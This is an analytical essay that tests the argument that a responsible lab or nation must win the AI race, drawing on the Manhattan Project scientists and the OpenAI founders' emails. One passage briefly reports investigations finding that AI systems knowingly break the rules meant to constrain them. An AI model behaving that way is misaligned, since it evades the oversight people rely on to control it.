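# The Argument That a Responsible Lab or Nation Must Win the AI Race, and How Employees Can Judge It

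## The argument for getting there first, premise by premise

The race argument is that a responsible actor must reach powerful AI first because a worse actor otherwise will. Company leaders use it to explain why they are building a technology they themselves call dangerous, and politicians use it to explain why their country must not slow down. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives a short version. It describes the company's work as "a calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to less careful ones. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) restated the bet as a preference for safety-focused companies to lead rather than step aside. The paraphrase is slightly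 stronger than the original, since a company can be at the frontier without leading.

Almost every version of the argument uses these terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. Both definitions come from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a paper on the international politics of AI. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round better. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering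 now depends on coding agents.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. **Inevitability.** Someone will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. **Decisive lead.** Whoever is first, or far enough ahead, gains lasting dominance.
3. **Worse rival.** The rival would build it less safely, or use it less justly, than we would.
4. **Own trustworthiness.** We can build it safely and would use the resulting power well.

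Therefore we must get there first.

If the technology is not inevitable, everyone could choose not to build it, or to wait. If the winner does not gain a decisive lead, coming second is disappointing but not disastrous. If the rival is no worse than we are, or we are no better than the rival, it matters little who wins. Speakers seldom state all four premises. The sentence in *Claude's Constitution* combines inevitability with a comparison between careful and careless developers, but does not mention lasting dominance. It therefore supports taking part. The stronger conclusion that "we must win" also needs the decisive-lead premise.

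Even if all four premises are true, the argument also requires that racing improve the odds of a good outcome. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would shorten the time available for safety research and draw money and people away from it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) go further and call a race to superintelligence self-defeating.

### What would count as evidence

Inevitability is a claim about what other people would do if we stopped, so the relevant evidence is their plans, their resources and how much their pace depends on ours. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That makes it hard to believe that one company's withdrawal would stop the pursuit of AGI. But a programme may lack the means to build it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,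 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, expects the rising cost of training to leave very few organisations able to build the most advanced systems. He also notes that very few companies supply high-end chips, which might give governments a way to constrain all of those organisations. Bengio grants that scientists may already have found most of the principles behind AGI. That supports the claim that someone will build it eventually, but the race argument needs the stronger claim that if we held back, someone else would build it about as soon, and no more carefully.

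The usual reference for the decisive-lead premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a more specific test, which is having an effective countermeasure to every move that opponents could make. Both standards are so high that neither a dominant market share nor a somewhat better air force would meet them.

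*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small lead is supposed to grow into such an advantage. AI systems take over most AI research, so the pace of human experts no longer limits progress and the gap between the leader and everyone else widens by itself. The leader then uses its systems for military research, which could produce capabilities such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and huge coordinated drone swarms. Finally, it uses these capabilities, or the threat of them, to shut down every other AI programme.

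Each of these steps could fail. Katzke and Futerman point out that an advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine its credible threat of retaliation, and that the advantage might never appear if the technology spread gradually, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists basic open research questions, including what the advantage would look like, how intelligent the systems would have to be, and whether cyberattacks alone would be enough.

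In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure over roughly that period, and in 2024 drew $109 billion in private AI investment compared with China's $9.3 billion. This is strong evidence against durable leads under ordinary conditions. It is weaker evidence against the strongest form of the premise, because people who hold it expect the pattern to change once AI does the research. Votes on chatbot answers are also a poor guide to military power.

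So the premise depends on whether AI has a threshold. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, asks who "won" electricity, cars or computers. A few inventors got rich, and today every developed country has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI would resemble the bomb only if it reached a point of runaway self-improvement. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken a similar position in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. He argued that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, but that without them there was little reason to think AI was exceptional.

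If a system can go from slightly above human level to vastly beyond it in days, its makers have almost no time to find and fix its flaws. The scenario that makes a lead most decisive is therefore also the one in which "we can build it safely" is hardest to believe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, answers that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the leader would want to use it that way, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. Useful evidence of that concern would be a time when the lab or nation accepted a serious competitive setback for the sake of safety.

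The worse-rival premise makes two comparisons: how each side would use power, and whether it would keep control of its AI. A rival could be worse in one respect but not the other, since a repressive government might run a more careful laboratory than a democratic one. Bengio believes that democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies and calls the contest with China a "tragic dilemma", but adds that if humanity loses control of a superintelligence, it will not matter which political system anyone preferred. A rival's form of government is good evidence about how it would use power, but judging whether it would keep control of its AI requires looking at its safety research, testing and rules.

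The argument also assumes that the rival is racing. Abiri quotes China's president, Xi Jinping, calling AI a "strategic technology" and urging the country to occupy the high ground in its core technologies. But Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence in particular, and they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one.

An actor in the race has an interest in judging itself trustworthy. Bengio wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to make AGI or superintelligence behave as its developers intend. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues cited official and company investigations of incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. The premise also concerns people, because lasting dominance would outlast whoever won it, and the good intentions of today's chief executive or president are weak evidence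 about their successors. Stronger evidence would be promises the organisation has kept when doing so was against its interests, and outsiders with the power to hold it to them.

### Whose lead?

The argument sounds similar whether "we" means a company, a government or a group of allies, but who would end up with the power differs greatly. Amadori and colleagues collect examples of each. In a pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of only months could be decisive for the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that democracies together might turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage".

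In the 2014 discussion, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Katja Grace found this plausible but doubted that any small group inside the country could have done the same. Christiano thought an economically dominant AI firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources for itself. On this view, a company's lead lasts only as long as a government tolerates it, unless the company's AI becomes strong enough to defy the government, which would be far more alarming than business success.

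An argument for one kind of lead is poor support for another. Even if a democracy's lead over an autocracy would be good, it does not follow that any particular American company should be ahead of the others, since the democracy leads whichever of them wins. To justify its own lead, a company has to show that it is better than its domestic competitors, and comparisons with Beijing cannot show that. A national lead also does not guarantee that the nation's citizens stay in charge. Rendall and colleagues observe that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators at home. Similarly, an alliance's lead belongs to the alliance only if its members have a say in how the systems are used. Askell and colleagues accept that some actors may need to develop dangerously powerful capabilities, but their examples are "legitimate national governments and coalitions", not companies.

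### From leading to escaping checks

People who conclude that we should lead often then treat anything that slows or checks us as a danger in itself. Abiri calls this step, when it concerns regulation, the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". In 2025 the US senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The same year, OpenAI told the federal government that state AI rules could undermine national security, Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and Anthropic urged the government to eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid deployment. Abiri finds a narrower version in China, which dropped blanket licensing from its draft rules for generative AI in 2023 but kept its controls on content.

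None of the four premises is about rules, boards or courts, so this step needs its own defence. Abiri argues that it rests on three assumptions: a burst of speed must produce a lasting lead, the safeguard must cause enough delay to matter, and arriving first must add more security than hasty deployment takes away. All three may sometimes hold. A licensing process that held a model back for a year could use up a lead of several months, particularly if the rival faced nothing similar, though a duty to publish safety tests probably could not. Abiri maintains that good rules often speed up innovation, but much of the research on that question concerns environmental regulation, and it would be surprising if AI oversight never caused any delay. A general appeal to the race is therefore not enough, because the assumptions have to be defended for each safeguard.

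Much of the reason to trust an actor with great power is that other people can stop it. A company that cites its board, its outside testers and the law as reasons to trust it also undermines part of its own case when it starts describing them as handicaps. The same applies to a government that talks this way about its legislature, and to an employer that talks this way about staff who want to raise a concern in public.

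### Belief, motivated belief and pretext

A person who makes the race argument may believe it sincerely and on good grounds, having examined each premise and being ready to change course if the evidence changes. Another may believe it just as sincerely, but mainly because it permits what they already wanted to do, such as run the company or stay in a fascinating and well-paid job. This is rationalisation, and people often do not notice themselves doing it. Bengio says the uncertainty about future risks is so large that a group of developers can readily convince themselves they will solve the safety problem in time. A third person may use the argument as a pretext without believing it.

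Rendall and colleagues write that some people who promote the story of a race with China probably believe it, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat, and that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. The industry's interest is a reason to check the claims carefully. It does not show whether a given executive believes the argument on good grounds, is rationalising, or is using it as a pretext, because a company with a well-founded belief in the argument would profit from it too. An executive's reasons for making the argument also do not determine whether it is true. They matter mostly for how a listener can respond. New evidence may persuade someone who holds the belief on good grounds, but a person who is rationalising will tend to explain it away, and only outside pressure is likely to help against a pretext.

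### Why employees matter

Building frontier AI still takes people. Askell and colleagues observe that those who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that enough refusals could stop the attempt. They want Claude to regard itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse such help even when Anthropic requests it. A company's engineers and researchers are already in this position, and they can ask questions, object or leave.

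Employees are also among the people the argument is meant to persuade. A researcher who thinks AI might be catastrophic needs a reason to help build it, and the race argument provides one. People can also apply the argument to their own job decisions, reasoning that if they turn a job down, someone less careful will take it. This version relies on the same premises of inevitability and a worse rival, and similar evidence can test it, such as who would really fill the post and what they would do differently. However, employees' leverage may not last. Askell and colleagues warn that advanced AI could do the work of the people whose cooperation power grabs used to require, and coding agents have already taken over a crucial part of the engineering.

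## The atomic bomb: scientists who joined to beat Germany

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, and people who want a national effort to build superintelligence often call for an AI "Manhattan Project". Many scientists joined the original because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. When the race ended, the Allies searched Germany's laboratories and files and questioned its scientists. Historians can therefore compare what the Manhattan Project scientists believed about Germany's work with what Germany was actually doing.

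### Why a German bomb seemed likely

In December 1938 scientists in Berlin discovered that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, who had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, drafted a warning to President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it on 2 August 1939. The letter (Einstein, 1939; reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment, 2005) described "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" as conceivable but far from certain. It ended with the little evidence they had about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and a senior German official's son was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium.

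In the letter, Einstein and Szilard asked for a supply of good ore, some funding, and an official to keep the government in touch with the physicists, but they did not propose a crash programme. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the letter did not reach Roosevelt until October. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, puts the first government grant at $6,000 and total spending by November 1941 at about $300,000.

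By the summer of 1942 the Americans had more evidence, and Houghton argues that their fear was reasonable. Germany held the uranium mines at Joachimsthal, had probably captured a large stock of Belgian ore, and controlled the only plant in Europe that made heavy water, which can slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. A German physicist had published an article on exploiting nuclear energy in 1939. Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading theorists, had toured the United States in the summer of that year, turned down several jobs and returned to Germany. Szilard also passed on a third-hand report that the Germans had already achieved a chain reaction.

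Almost all of this was evidence of what Germany could do. The chain-reaction report was the main exception, and it was false. The Americans knew very little about how hard Germany was trying, so they assumed that a capable enemy would be trying hard. On 22 June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that he did not see how the Americans could catch up unless the Germans had missed something. That same month, Germany's own uranium committee decided that separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs was too difficult in wartime, and turned to reactors for powering ships. The Manhattan Project began two months later.

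### What Alsos found

In 1943 the government gave General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, complete control of atomic intelligence, so he was responsible both for building the bomb and for judging the evidence about whether anyone else was building one. His Alsos mission, a small team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German physicists and their papers.

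Alsos entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944. According to Houghton, the soldiers found a group of German scientists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. The scientists gave away little, but their letters and papers showed that as late as August 1944 the Germans had only recently started work on a reactor and had separated no significant amount of uranium-235, the form used in bombs. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of Alsos, judged that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

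Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, was in France and heard the results from Goudsmit. He told Eisenhower's chief of staff that Eisenhower could take another couple of years to win the war if he needed to, because there would be no German bomb. The army therefore did not need to speed up its attack on Germany and risk heavier casualties. Groves was more guarded, reporting that the papers tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. Some caution was sensible, since the main German laboratories were still in enemy hands. Work on the American bomb continued despite Bush's assurance to the army.

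Later research makes the German effort look weaker still. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, modelled the reactor that Heisenberg built in April 1945. A reactor keeps running only if each round of atom splitting causes at least as many splits in the next round. In Heisenberg's reactor, each round caused about 94% as many. To keep running, it would have needed roughly twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water as he used, probably more of both than Germany had. German graphite, the alternative to heavy water, contained too much boron to work.

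The premise that the rival was worse was about as clearly true as it could ever be, but the belief that Germany was about to build a bomb was wrong. The Allies could judge from the Nazi government's character what it might do with a bomb, but not whether it was close to having one.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. In a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he recalled agonising for months over whether to work on a bomb. He asked his old professor in Poland, who told him to follow his conscience but said he would not do it himself. Germany's conquest of Poland convinced Rotblat to do the work. He reasoned that Hitler would not dare to use a bomb if the other side had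 one too. This justification would not hold if Germany had no bomb.

Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, in early 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the bomb project", he recalled that Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' that March and said that "the real purpose in making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets". Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting the Germans, and he felt that the remark betrayed an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West.

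Rotblat also saw how much money, industry and labour the bomb required. He reasoned that if the Americans needed this long, the Germans would not build one first. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, he asked to go home.

Chadwick took Rotblat's request to leave to the head of security at Los Alamos, who produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. The file's only factual basis was that Rotblat had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules, to help her with a personal difficulty. The agents had included dates and details of conversations, which Rotblat could show were invented. The security chief admitted that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why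 he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back.

Rotblat's essay also gives the reasons he heard from colleagues who stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Some put off the debate further because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work was used. This is one man's recollection, forty years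 later, of colleagues whose choice he had rejected, but it is still useful because only one of the reasons he lists, saving American lives, is an argument that the bomb was needed.

### How reliable is his account?

Rotblat gave two accounts of the dinner. In the interview, he remembered Groves describing the Soviets as one purpose of the project, which is much weaker than "the real purpose", and in the essay he concedes that the exact words are uncertain. The substance is still credible, because Groves testified at the 1954 security hearing of Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

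Rotblat's motives are harder to settle. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his own papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his leaving "far more complicated" than the essay's moral version, "but no less noble". Rotblat told Sherwin that the cover story about his wife was partly true. She had last written to him in December 1939, and in 1945 he learned that she had not survived. Chadwick also saw advantages for British physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool. The historian Dieter Hoffmann considers Brown's full biography more a hero's story than a critical study, so a sceptic might question Rotblat's motives more than Brown does.

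This makes his case weaker evidence that the moral argument would have been enough by itself, but it doesn't cast doubt on what Alsos found or on the fact that he left before the bomb was finished.

### New reasons for the same bomb

The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, says the project's goal gradually shifted from deterring Germany to striking Japan first. On this view, scientists such as Szilard, who pushed for the bomb early, later opposed its use because the project's goal had changed, not because they had changed their minds.

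Some of those in charge may never have shared the scientists' reason for building the bomb. IEER's *always the target* quotes a memorandum of April 1945 in which Groves told the Secretary of War that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Germany was collapsing by then, so Groves had reason to make the plan look consistent. But minutes from May 1943 show that the project's supervising committee already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target.

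Robert Wilson, who led the group Rotblat worked in, called a meeting at Los Alamos to discuss what the bomb would do to the world. He later recalled Oppenheimer arguing that they should finish it so that the nations founding the United Nations would know such a weapon existed. This serious argument persuaded Wilson, but it was completely different from the one that had brought most of the scientists there. In Jon Else's documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), Wilson said he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated, but that the idea of leaving was simply not in the air.

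At the project's laboratory in Chicago, the main work was finished and scientists had more time to think about how the bomb should be used. In June 1945, a committee of seven of them, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote the Franck Report. They said that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so fast. They expected other countries to have bombs within years, and argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before observers from many countries. Later that month, a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

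Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. He and 69 others signed the final version, dated 17 July 1945. They wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed, and that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified unless the United States had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wrote, the president should weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, which led to Groves. It reached the War Department's leadership on 1 August, while Truman was at the Potsdam conference, and there is no evidence that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged Edward Teller from circulating a copy.

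### The case for staying

The people who stayed had better arguments available than most of those on Rotblat's list. The war with Japan was still going on. The battle of Okinawa, which ended in June 1945, killed about 12,000 Americans and more than 100,000 Japanese, and an invasion of the main islands seemed likely to be worse. Someone who believed that the bomb could prevent this had a strong reason to finish it, whatever had happened in Germany.

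A scientist might also reasonably not have wanted Stalin to be the only one with the bomb. Once physicists knew that uranium could split, no American decision could keep the bomb from other countries for good. Events partly support this reasoning. Houghton notes that American experts thought 1953 the earliest likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the first test came in 1949. But the American effort had itself sped up the Soviet one, because Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the same British team as Rotblat, gave the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb. The American monopoly lasted four years and did not bring lasting dominance, which counts against the decisive-lead premise in the case where that premise might have seemed safest.

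Finally, leaving would have achieved little, because the project was too large for the loss of one physicist to make much difference. Staying also gave the Franck committee and Szilard some authority when they wrote to the government.

These are good reasons, and a careful person could have stayed because of them. But they supported a different project from the one Rotblat had joined. The CERN Courier notes that Japan was commonly known to lack the resources to make a bomb, so there was no Japanese bomb to deter, and the argument from Japan was an argument for using the weapon. Anyone who had joined for deterrence therefore had a new decision to make. The signatories in Chicago made it, and some supporters of using the bomb no doubt did too, but Wilson's account suggests that many people at Los Alamos never noticed they had a decision to make.

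### What the staff could have known

In 1942 nobody on the American side could have known that Germany had given up on a bomb. By the middle of 1944 a physicist at Los Alamos could have made a good guess without secret information about Germany, as Rotblat did, by asking whether a country losing a war could match the size of the American effort.

Very few people were told that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat told Sherwin that he heard it in October 1944 from Chadwick, who received intelligence early as head of the British team. The date, which is before Strasbourg, surprised Sherwin, but Rotblat was certain of it because the news had settled his decision to leave. Groves and Bush had the Strasbourg findings by December, but Sherwin understood that Los Alamos did not hear of them until much later. If so, most of the staff worked through that winter without knowing the fact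 most relevant to why they were there. Rotblat, the one colleague who had acted on it, was under orders not to explain his reasons.

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test and three months before Hiroshima. Everyone could see that the original reason for building the bomb had gone, but the scientists could not assess the new reason, the war with Japan. American codebreakers were reading cables in which Tokyo sought Soviet help to negotiate an end to the war, but the scientists did not see them. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that even the four senior scientists who advised military use "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

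## OpenAI's founding: a rival to Google, and the dispute over who would control it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory meant to compete with Google. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Greg Brockman, an engineer; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher from Google. Musk later sued Altman and Brockman, and the case made many of the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, along with others that OpenAI published in its own defence. The emails are a rare record of people arguing in private about who should control AGI, though opposing sides in a lawsuit chose what to release and some passages are redacted.

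### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the researchers would get start-up-style pay if the project succeeded, and the project would support all regulation.

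Altman gave no evidence for the inevitability premise, and his version of it was too weak to support his conclusion. Even if nobody can stop AI forever, Google might have needed decades to build it, and a new competitor might make Google hurry. He did not explain why Google would be a worse winner or state the decisive-lead premise. He based the case for trusting his own side on a legal structure and regulation, not on good intentions alone. He also moved quickly from "someone other than Google" to a project of his own, though others might have been better placed to run one.

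A month later Altman described the plan in more detail. The project would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and thought the safest. A foundation would use the technology for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. This gave five people the final say in a plan meant to spread power widely. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

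The founders soon replaced that committee with an ordinary nonprofit board but kept the language about spreading power. Musk's draft of the launch announcement promised that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated". In April 2016 he told an aide that the founders had created OpenAI so that AI's power would be "not controlled by any one company or person".

### The fear of DeepMind

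Of their rivals, the founders worried most about DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, which Google had bought in 2014. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make the whole team "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be terrible if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that year, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, he told Sutskever that their rivals were playing the Super Bowl while OpenAI played the "Puppy Bowl".

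The founders had good evidence that DeepMind was strong. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, later put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding compute. The founders had much less evidence about what Hassabis wanted. In the published emails, they repeat the fear that he would rule the world, but they cite nothing he had said or done to justify it, and the emails don't include his side. The Manhattan Project's scientists had also known more about what Germany could do than about what it was doing, but they had ample evidence of the Nazi government's character.

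Musk wrote that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sensible advice if the only harm from overestimating them is working too hard. It is more dangerous when people are deciding how much power to give someone to beat a competitor, because overestimating the competitor can make almost any concession look necessary.

Openness, one of the founders' safeguards against concentrated power, also weakened early. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger from AI. Sutskever replied that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". There was a serious safety reason to withhold research, since an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could use it to build an unsafe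 system. But if OpenAI kept its most powerful methods secret, the promise to distribute power would depend on whoever controlled OpenAI.

### The cost of keeping up

By 2017 the founders believed they needed far more compute. Sutskever explained why to Musk in June. Large clusters of chips had been useful mainly for running many experiments at once, so a university lab could still compete with Google. But researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of chips in one very large experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times bigger.

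In July he estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000, which would cost up to about $18 million over the following year. He saw reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI. He also wanted OpenAI, which had begun as a counterweight to Google, to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras.

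Sutskever's forecasts made the matter seem urgent. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. He also thought that in as little as four years, researchers with the right algorithm might produce AGI in an overnight experiment. Robotics was not solved by 2020, but he was right that compute would become central and very expensive.

Brockman reported that month that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk sent them an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, which was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed "100%" and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project. Altman also reportedly told US officials that year about a Chinese AGI project. Musk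 and Brockman had favoured the change before they raised China as another reason for it. Musk's worry about theft may have been reasonable, but neither man explained why a for-profit company would be harder to steal from.

### Musk's terms

In August, OpenAI's software beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step, and the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company.

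Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, sent Musk a summary of Brockman's and Sutskever's concerns on 28 August. The two would accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he spent enough time on the company. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power distributed after two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and said they should go and start a company. A week later, Brockman understood Musk to be almost immovable on owning 50 to 60% of the shares.

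On 13 September Musk himself described his terms. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes. If everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose".

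This was a real offer to give up control, but it depended on Musk still wanting to do so later. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept their four-to-three majority.

### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September, when they had been about to make a final commitment, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had kept quiet about several concerns because they feared damaging the relationship or losing their partners. They also wrote that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because thinking seriously about success had seemed "hubristic".

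Their first argument was that Musk's bargaining contradicted what he said. He had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but during the negotiation he had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. He had also said he hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the job so that everyone would know he was in charge. They predicted that as the company approached AGI he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". They also disagreed with Musk's claim that their greatest power was their ability to leave, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter much more than any individual in it.

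Their second argument was about the company's structure. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and OpenAI existed to prevent one. They argued that it made no sense to choose a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he wanted, when a different one would rule that out.

Musk's bargaining for control suggests, but does not prove, that he would have refused to give it up. People who put a lot of money into a young company often want to run it, and they may still be willing to give up control later. The argument about structure is stronger because it does not depend on knowing Musk's intentions. Even someone who believed his promises could worry that he would change, or that a successor would inherit his powers.

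But the structural argument works only if there is an alternative, and Sutskever and Brockman did not describe one. Two days later, Zilis reported that the two men thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. If Google was otherwise certain to win, a supporter of Musk could have argued that his control was the lesser danger. But that would mean risking one dictator out of fear of another, so the supporter would have needed evidence that Musk would be safer than Hassabis, and Musk offered none in the published emails.

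Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They praised his thinking and credited him with holding firm on long-term control, which they had been ready to ignore. But they could not fully trust his judgement, because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

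They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that they had not pushed on the question of control because their shares seemed good enough. People rarely describe their own rationalisation so clearly. Both still believed in OpenAI's mission, but they had stopped asking an awkward question because the deal suited them.

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He told them to either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit. He said he would not fund them until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. The next morning, Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

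### From nonprofit to capped profit

The founders kept the nonprofit for the moment but still lacked money. Altman explored selling a new cryptocurrency to the public, and some of the safety team raised concerns. Musk refused to support the idea, and the founders abandoned it. In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He and Karpathy thought that only Tesla could pay for a serious competitor, though Musk considered even Tesla's chances small. According to OpenAI's blog post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), the team did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left in February.

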